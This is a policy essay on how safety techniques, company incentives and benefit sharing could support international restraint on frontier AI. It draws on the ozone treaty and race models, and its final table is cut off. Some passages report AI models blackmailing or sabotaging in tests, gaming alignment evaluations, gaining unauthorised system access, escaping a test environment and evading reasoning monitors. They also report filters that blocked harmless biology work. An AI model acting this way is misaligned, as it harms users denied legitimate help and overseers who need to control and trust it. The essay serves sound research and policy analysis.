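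Where only money was at stake, most outcomes depended on the size and design of the incentives. The seal treaty gave each reluctant state a share of the gains from its own restraint. France received less than its costs, while the refrigerant plants received far more than theirs. The tanker rules offered no payments and raised costs, but they worked because cheating was visible and ships needed access to the ports. Cheaper solar power needs no enforcement where it provides the full service at a lower price, but it has had much less effect elsewhere.

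Eight well-known cases can't establish a general rule, and the two military ones differ in many ways besides rivalry. They do suggest that payments can delay a weapons programme and reward countries that were already inclined to hold back. But the more a government fears a rival, the more it gives up by holding back, and a fixed payment doesn't reduce that fear. American protection did reduce it for Germany, Japan and South Korea, but that was a security commitment, not a payment for lost income.

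## Could better safety techniques make AI restraint cheap?

Refrigerator makers could give up CFCs once another chemical cooled just as well. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent would be a technique that makes a powerful system safe without weakening it, delaying it or making it much more expensive.

Two other kinds of technology could help. A narrower system, such as one that only predicts the shapes of proteins, can replace a general system for some uses, much as hydrocarbons replaced CFCs in sprays but not in car air conditioners. Verification tools let a government check what other countries' computers are doing. Like the ballast tanks that port inspectors could look for, they make cheating easier to see, but they don't replace anything or change what a country gives up by holding back.

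The comparison with CFCs also depends on what an agreement would restrict. If it banned unsafe systems, a good safety technique would make complying easier. If it limited how capable any system could be, states would still lose the benefits of more capable systems. A safety technique might be a reason to lift the limit, but it wouldn't reduce that loss while the limit was in place.

### What safety costs today

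The safety tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) takes the term from the researcher Paul Christiano. It originally meant what a developer loses by deploying an aligned system, one that acts according to human values, instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

In 2022, OpenAI researchers made an early measurement of how alignment training affects a model's abilities. They trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions and found that it got worse at some standard tests, including reading and translation. Mixing in some of the original training material removed much of the loss. People who compared answers preferred an instruction-trained model to one without this training that was more than a hundred times its size, so in their judgment the training improved the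 answers.

More recent work also found little loss of performance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude model. It searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip and tested the result. The agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault.

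The measured capabilities did not decline, partly because the researchers rejected any method that reduced them. The experiment therefore shows that these faults can be fixed without reducing measured capabilities, but not that a typical fix would avoid reducing them. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody tested. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

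In a larger test, a weaker Claude model worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The best method needed just over 2,000 training examples, which is very few for a model of that size.

Companies also pay for safety each time someone uses a model, because they run filters to detect dangerous requests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in early 2026 that filters against biological weapons made up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16 percent of total computing in some recent launches. On a computing bill of $1 billion, these shares would be $50 million and $160 million.

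Filters also block harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its filter diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a better filter later cut these diversions by about 85 percent. But Fable 5 still did not answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for much of their work.

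Safeguards may cost a company more in lost customers than in computing. Amodei listed strong biological safeguards among steps that were "very costly to us commercially", in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The statement gives no figures, and a chief executive answering critics has reason to stress the sacrifice.

The remaining drawback is delay. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, and Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

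How much a six-week delay matters depends on the developer's lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of that lead. This is harder to absorb than a 5 percent computing bill, which a company can pay out of its revenue, because money cannot recover the lost time.

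### Whether the technique exists yet

Low costs matter only if the techniques work. Public tests could already measure the faults in Chen and colleagues' experiment. An agreement on frontier AI would need techniques that also prevent dangerous behaviour in untested situations.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this difference in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional situations in which an AI system could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent.

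Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning worked much better. They cut the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set cut it to about 1 percent. But this training did less to improve the model's behaviour in broader audits. A developer that relied on the original test could therefore think it had solved the problem when it had mainly taught the model to pass that test.

The researchers then trained the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. The model matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the training text, and did better on the broader audit. Another experiment reduced blackmail from 65 percent of cases to 19 percent by training on fictional stories and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. So some cheap training does carry over to new situations,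 although these experiments used older and weaker models.

Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models are also harder to monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so a person who reads its written reasoning may miss what the model is doing.

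Failures have also occurred outside fictional tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards during evaluations, and a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

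In July 2026, METR, a group that evaluates frontier AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's evidence was good enough to confidently rule out misalignment. If the risk is low because models are still too weak to do great harm, it could rise as they improve.

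Frontier AI today looks more like refrigeration in 1987 than like aerosol sprays, because a few promising substitutes exist but none is finished. The refrigeration problem was easier, though. Chemists knew that a molecule without chlorine would spare the ozone layer, and engineers could measure whether it cooled a refrigerator. Cotra points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether models score well on alignment tests only because training has taught them to do well on the tests.

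The ozone treaty created a market for substitutes that companies had stopped developing. A rule that developers must show a system is safe before training a stronger one might create a similar market for safety research. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would reduce the time left for alignment work and draw researchers and money away from it.

### Adding rivalry to the ten countries

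In the original example, a substitute that cut the cost of restraint from 4 to 0.5 was enough for all ten countries to hold back. Suppose the restraint is now a limit on frontier AI. A state that goes ahead while the others hold back also gains a competitive advantage over them, perhaps in trade, spying or military power. If the advantage is worth a, the state holds back only if

b − c ≥ a.

The table shows what a state gains by holding back when b = 1.

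| Cost of restraint, c | No competitive advantage | Competitive advantage of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 |

Even if restraint subtracts nothing from a state's payoff, a state still does better by going ahead alone when the advantage is worth 3. If all ten states hold back, each gets 10. One that goes ahead alone gets 12, with 9 from the others' restraint and 3 from its advantage. If all ten go ahead, nobody has an advantage and each gets 0. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, although the states now have more to lose if cooperation fails.

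The cost would have to fall to −2, meaning the safe choice would have to be worth 2 more to the state than the unsafe one, leaving aside its effect on rivals. This may be possible in some markets. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were not safe. But a government that wants a system for hacking an enemy's networks may not need the safety features that ordinary customers demand. A payment of 2 could also close the gap, if the state trusted the others to keep paying it.

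A ban on unsafe systems is different because a state could still build a powerful system. If the safe version is just as capable and arrives just as early, a state that uses it gives up no advantage, so a is zero. Any safety tax of up to 1 is then acceptable. If the safe version is weaker or later, the shortfall hurts the state directly and also gives rivals an advantage.

Suppose a safety technique has a benefit worth 1 to a state but requires money and computing worth 0.2, and each week of delay gives rivals an advantage worth 0.1. With a six-week delay, the state gains 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2 by using the technique. If the delay is twelve weeks instead, the state loses 0.4 and would rather build the unsafe version. Techniques that save time may therefore encourage restraint more than ones that save money.

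These numbers depend on the assumption that going ahead brings an advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the common argument that a country which slows down for safety checks becomes more vulnerable. An unreliable weapon or a system that escapes control would harm its owner too, so the true value of a may be small or even negative. But a government acts on what it believes. If it thinks a is 3, better safety techniques will not persuade it to hold back, even if its estimate is wrong.

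### How a race affects spending on safety

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the first formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. A disaster becomes more likely if the winner has taken too few. In the model, more teams and greater hostility between them can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill for winning the race.

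Suppose, for example, that two teams have 8 and 6 units of capability, and each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If the weaker team takes no precautions, the stronger team can add nearly 2 units of safety and still win. If the weaker team has 7.5 units of capability instead, the stronger team can add less than 0.5. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe later studied how the gap between a leader and its competitors affects the danger.

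Jensen and colleagues let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In simplified notation,

performance = B · (computing for performance)^β

odds of no disaster = A · (computing for safety)^α · performance^(−θ).

A higher A means that the same amount of computing produces more safety, and a higher θ means that safety requires more computing as the system gets more powerful. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms everyone.

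Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its computing for both purposes. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 1), or about 0.71, so a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster would fall to about 86 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling would raise the chance from 90 percent to about 91 percent. Cheaper computing therefore makes a race between identical developers more dangerous when θ is greater than α/β, and safer when θ is smaller.

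Helping a cautious developer can make the race less safe. Jensen and colleagues find that a subsidy to one developer can first reduce safety by making the race closer. Only a large enough subsidy puts the developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Supporting a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps, but supporting one that is only slightly more concerned often makes matters worse. A government that backs its own country's more careful company could therefore reduce safety if that company is only slightly more careful than its rivals.

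*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that competition itself encourages risk-taking. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Differences in general appetite for risk did not fully explain the results. Laboratory participants are not governments or companies, but the pattern suggests that a safety technique must appeal to competitors who are behind as well as to the leader.

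### When cheaper safety increases the danger

A safety technique can also make it attractive to build something that was previously too dangerous. Suppose two rival states would each gain 3 by building a powerful system, whatever the other does, and a disaster would cost each of them 20. If each system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, a state that builds one alone faces an expected loss of 4 from disaster, which is more than the 3 it gains, so neither state builds and there is no risk.

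Now a new technique halves the chance to 10 percent. The expected loss falls to 2, so both states build. The chance of a disaster is now

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent.

Each state gains 3 from its system but expects to lose 3.8 from disasters, so both are worse off than when neither dared to build. If the technique had cut the chance of disaster to 5 percent per system, each state would have had a net gain of about 1, although the world would still face a risk it had avoided before.

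The technique helps if the states would have gone ahead anyway. Suppose building a system is worth 5 to each state. Both build even if each system has a 20 percent risk of causing a disaster, which makes the total chance of a disaster 36 percent. Halving the risk per system reduces the total to 19 percent. This second case seems closer to the current situation, since several companies and governments are already racing to build more powerful AI. But a safety technique could still persuade a cautious government to join the race, or a company to skip a pause.

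Developers may also use safer techniques to go faster, as a driver with better brakes may drive closer to the car in front. Suppose each unit of speed is worth 4 to a developer, it would lose 20 in a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 0.1 times the square of its speed. Then suppose a new technique lowers the 0.1 to 0.05.

| | Speed chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Old technique | 1 | 10% |
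| New technique | 2 | 20% |
| New technique, with speed limited to 1.2 | 1.2 | 7.2% |

The safety technique doubles the danger because the developer doubles its speed. With a limit on speed, the technique makes development safer, even though the limit is above the original speed. A shortage of chips could have the same effect as a formal limit.

This perverse result occurs only in some races. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a higher A leads two identical developers to spend more on performance. But if α and β are both 0.5, solving the equations shows that the extra spending never cancels out the safety gain, partly because each extra unit of performance adds less to the chance of winning than the last. The model assumes a fixed number of developers, so it leaves out the risk that cheaper safety will attract new ones.

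Overconfidence is a separate problem. In the same model, developers who believe safety is cheap spend less on it, so if they overestimate how well a technique works, they may end up with less safety than they would have had without the technique. This could realistically happen with techniques that improve test scores more than behaviour outside the tests.

### Systems that do less

A narrower system would avoid some of these dangers because it would lack the abilities that cause them. Developers can train a system for one task, or remove dangerous knowledge from a general one. Anthropic has studied a method that confines knowledge with both good and harmful uses to separate modules within a language model. The developer can then turn these modules off for the public and on for approved researchers.

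But beneficial and dangerous abilities often rest on the same knowledge. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating a component of snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A system without knowledge of toxins would be safer but less useful for finding drugs. The early version of Fable 5's filter was a crude example of the same problem.

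Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a different kind of substitute. Their draft treaty would let people keep using today's AI systems but stop the advance towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

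Existing systems may provide most of what a hospital wants if it uses AI to summarise records. They provide much less of what a government wants if it fears a rival's military systems. A state that makes do with current AI still gives up the competitive advantage of going further, so existing systems can lower c a great deal while leaving a at 3. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up future benefits and the American lead in AI, but they accept these losses because they think the alternative risks human extinction.

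### Checks that reveal less

If cheap safety cannot remove the incentive to go ahead, states will need to know whether others are holding back. Suppose restraint is free, so that a state gains 2 by going ahead alone, and the other nine can impose a penalty worth 5 if they catch it. The penalty deters cheating if they have at least a 40 percent chance of detecting it. If restraint costs 4, the state gains 6 by going ahead, and the penalty wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. Cheaper safety can therefore make an agreement enforceable even when it can't make it self-enforcing, provided the threat of punishment is believable.

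AI chips give inspectors something physical to look for. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which come from a few suppliers. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, governments would draw on supply records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and inspections to locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them.

Intrusive checks can expose confidential information, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal information, but the published version leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this evidence to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. If an American company is this cautious about what it shows the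 public, governments will be far more cautious about what they show foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

A better tool would confirm that a data centre was keeping to the limit without revealing the model, the data or the training method. This would reduce the drawbacks of being inspected, and so of joining an agreement. Unlike a safety technique, the tool could help even if AI systems became no safer.

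Openness could also change how states race. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a close rival gives each a reason to cut corners on safety. Jensen and colleagues cite later work by Emery-Xu and others in which public knowledge of capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A tool that reveals only whether a state is obeying the limit avoids much of this problem, since it need not show who is ahead.

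Chip monitoring becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with less computing. In five years, a model trained just below the permitted computing limit could be much more capable than one trained just below it today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research into better training methods. Inspectors cannot check compliance with that restriction by counting chips, so they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

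## What AI companies stand to gain or lose from restraint

DuPont backed limits on CFCs once it expected to earn more from the replacements. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on frontier AI. Neither company has a replacement to sell, so profit from a substitute doesn't explain their support.

### Who would gain and who would lose

In a hypothetical market with one leading AI developer and one follower, the leader earns 60 a year and spends 30 of it on training its next model. The follower earns 30 and spends 20 on training. The table shows their yearly profits under different rules.

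| Rule | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 | 10 |
| The leader holds back alone | 15 | 50 |
| Both must stop at the leader's present level | 25 | 25 |
| Both need a licence that costs 12 a year | 38 | 0 |

A leader that holds back alone cuts its spending to 5 but loses 40 of its income to the follower. If both companies face the same limit, the follower catches up and competition lowers each company's income to 30, though each spends only 5. The licence would leave the follower with a loss of 2, so it would quit, and the leader would gain 20 of the follower's income.

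Unlike DuPont, which did best under a ban that covered everyone, this leader does best under a rule that its rival can't afford, and it would rather have no limit than a common one. But if it feels it has to slow down anyway, a common limit is worth 10 a year more to it than slowing down alone. OpenAI argues along these lines in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the company wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

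Other businesses have different stakes in a limit on frontier training:

| Group | Likely loss | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Income from better models, and eventually their lead | Lower training costs |
| Followers | The chance to overtake | Time to catch up |
| Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models | Perhaps the right to release new models | A smaller gap to the leaders |
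| Chipmakers | Sales of chips for training | Demand for chips that inspectors can monitor |
| Cloud providers | Sales of computing for training | Higher prices if new data centres are scarce |
| Safety and testing firms | Little, unless development stops | Work that the law requires |
| Insurers | Some premiums from AI businesses | Less risk of enormous claims |
| Business users | Better tools | Tools that change less often |

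Testing firms come closest to having a product that would sell better under limits on AI. Amodei wants a law under which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. But testers need new models to test, so they would gain from rules on development and lose from a halt. They are also far smaller than the companies whose models they test.

Owners of existing data centres could gain from bans on new ones, because they could charge more when capacity is scarce, much as CFC makers could when quotas cut supply. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned American expansion. But the largest cloud providers also plan to build new centres and own stakes in AI developers, so they have more reason to oppose such bans than to support them.

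Insurers can avoid the risk of AI-related claims without asking for limits on AI. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude such claims from business policies. Business users have not found their own replacement for AI, whereas electronics companies found one for CFC-113.

### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to guard the model against theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier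 models until its filters against misuse improve, and it is moving more than 100 additional staff into alignment, security and safeguards.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its effect on AI progress is probably much smaller, because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

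A second measure could matter more. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on better models. The wait applies to each new model, so its effects add up. Lifland estimates that if the wait stayed in place while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

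Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that this would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to investor pressure. By the same reasoning as in the earlier example, a company that adopted the full wait alone would bear the entire commercial cost.

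DuPont went much further in March 1988 by announcing that it would stop making CFCs. But CFCs were a small part of its revenue, while Anthropic's business depends almost entirely on its models. A company with other large sources of income, such as Google, could more easily afford to hold back. Yet according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' performance the day before Amodei's essay appeared.

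A promise to close old plants by a date that outsiders can check is one sign of a real shift in an industry. Anthropic gave a date when it announced a pause in pretraining, but its pause is harder to check. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training instead. Another replied to such doubts by pointing to the staff transfers, which are a sacrifice whatever the computers are doing. Independent evaluators inside the company could settle the question, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

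Investors did not appear to see the announcement as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, though other news may have moved them too.

### The dispute over a yardstick

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

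Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, then backed the idea on 30 November. They proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

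DuPont's first statement of support was similarly vague, but it still weakened the industry's opposition. In AI, the details could determine which company has to stop first.

Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. One company splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 200, so their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. A rule against going below 0.6 per token would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison of loss per token would place Anthropic closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would avoid this problem.

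Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models improve at tasks such as coding through rewards for good results. The figures below, from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, show how Anthropic rates four OpenAI models on overall capability.

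| Comparison | Loss | Anthropic's capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make the measured loss worse without making the model less capable. His third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

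Companies that dislike a limit might raise the same objections, but researchers with no model to sell share some of them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that developers could game the measure. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which is uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

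Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The research measure could restrict Anthropic early. METR found in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. A company that wanted only to restrain its rivals would have little reason to suggest the research measure.

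### Election spending on both sides

American CFC makers and users lobbied through one alliance, whereas AI companies and their executives have funded opposing campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and a few wealthy backers before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

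The largest network, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to replace state AI rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main funders as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million together. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A leading company has therefore broken with much of its industry, another of the signs seen in the ozone case.

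By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million directly on campaigns, according to Gage. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stronger safety rules or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. The second side's larger total is surprising, because companies that bear the cost of a rule usually organise better than the people it protects, but Anthropic's money helps to explain the difference.

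*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of spending records summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the two main AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. That included $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York. Bores lost his primary. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

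In November, the AI industry's biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans that AI super PACs supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats won heavily almost everywhere, so these losses don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. The local votes on data centres are clearer evidence about public opinion, since 40 of 41 went against the industry.

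Brockman's part in both campaigns is hard to interpret. He helped fund a network that opposes state rules, then co-wrote a proposal for shared limits. These positions are compatible if he wants one national rule for every competitor, which is roughly what DuPont wanted internationally. They are less so if the network also resists a strict federal law.

### Chipmakers and export controls

American export controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China show how chipmakers might respond to restraint, though they are not restraint in the sense used here, because they slow China's development without limiting America's. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the leading chipmaker Nvidia, called the controls a failure and said that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge that year on chips it could no longer sell there.

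Nvidia resembles the European CFC producers, which feared losing sales to a rule that favoured American competitors. It has argued against building remote shutdown switches into chips. But in December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software to show which country a chip was in. If an agreement required such checks, a chipmaker that already had them could gain sales. So far the software is closer to DuPont's early research on CFC substitutes than to the factories DuPont later built to make them, because any income Nvidia earns from the software does not depend on limits on AI.

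Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, so it has the opposite interest. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to keep the export controls and supports three bills to tighten them, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Concern about AI or protection of a lead

Leading the Future's backers hold that regulation entrenches established companies. The first table shows how this could happen. The licence drove out the follower, which raised the leader's profit from 30 to 38. Venture capitalists who invest in smaller companies have reason both to fear such a rule and to exaggerate the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules for its own benefit.

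The argument that AI companies are sincere about restraint rests on what they have given up. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its test environment. Anthropic has moved staff and postponed training. Amodei also opposes broad limits on state AI laws and wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Both positions leave Anthropic more exposed than it would be under a federal law that replaced state laws and this liability.

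ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's finding with Amodei's appeals for a slower pace. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence and that even its better safety practices are far from adequate. Amodei's defence is that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He may sincerely believe this, but it is also a very convenient belief for a company that sells frontier models.

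The kind of limit a company supports is better evidence of its motives than its general statements are. A company protecting its lead should favour expensive paperwork for all developers and oppose a common ceiling, which would let followers catch up. A company mainly worried about AI should accept the ceiling, exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, and let outsiders verify its compliance. It should also keep supporting the limit if a rival overtakes it or the limit would stop its own next model. Nobody can yet test whether a company would do this, because no numerical limit exists.

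The current evidence is consistent with mixed motives. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to regard the danger as serious enough to accept some losses, but both have asked for most of the restraint to apply to everyone. DuPont behaved similarly before it had built its new plants. But DuPont could expect its support for limits to grow once it had invested in substitutes, whereas an AI developer that keeps investing in larger models has more to lose each year from a limit.

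### Companies outside an agreement

If only the leader's government joins an agreement, the leader holds back alone and earns 15 a year instead of 30. If the follower's government joins too, the leader earns 25. The leader would therefore pay up to 15 a year for lobbying to keep its government out of the partial agreement, but no more than 5 to prevent the full one.

This threat is credible because, by Amodei's estimate, leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and no American company could slow down for that long without losing its present lead.

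Once a national law makes the leader hold back at home, extending the limit abroad raises its profit from 15 to 25, so it has reason to lobby for a treaty, as American CFC makers did. Hashim judges that strong federal AI legislation has become much more likely since the midterms. If it passes, American developers that now cite competition with China as an argument against limits may start pressing for China to accept the same limits.

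Until a rival state joins, members of an agreement could protect their companies by blocking AI services from outside, as the ozone treaty restricted imports of CFCs. But users could still download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. Controls on chips would be harder to avoid, because developers outside the agreement need chips for training. These controls would help protect AI developers in member states, but chipmakers would lose some of their largest foreign customers and so have more reason to oppose the agreement.

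## Could shared benefits persuade states to hold back on AI?

Cheaper safety techniques and company support may not persuade a state to hold back on AI if it would lose its competitive advantage by doing so. Governments could try to compensate such a state through benefit sharing, which means giving other states money earned from AI, use of AI systems, or the means to build them.

Many people want to share these gains for reasons unrelated to restraint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, more control for those countries over their own technology, and geopolitical aims such as winning support for international rules. Benefits serve as side payments only under the third motive, which can conflict with the other two. A government that would pay for AI tools in poor countries'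 hospitals anyway, out of concern for patients, can't credibly threaten to withhold them when a recipient breaks a rule.

### What a government could offer

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide the possible benefits into development resources, access to AI systems and financial proceeds. The table's first three rows are development resources, the next two are forms of access and the last two are financial.

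| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Could it spread dangerous capabilities? | Does it make the recipient more independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Not after delivery, but they age within a few years | Yes, unless someone monitors their use | Considerably |
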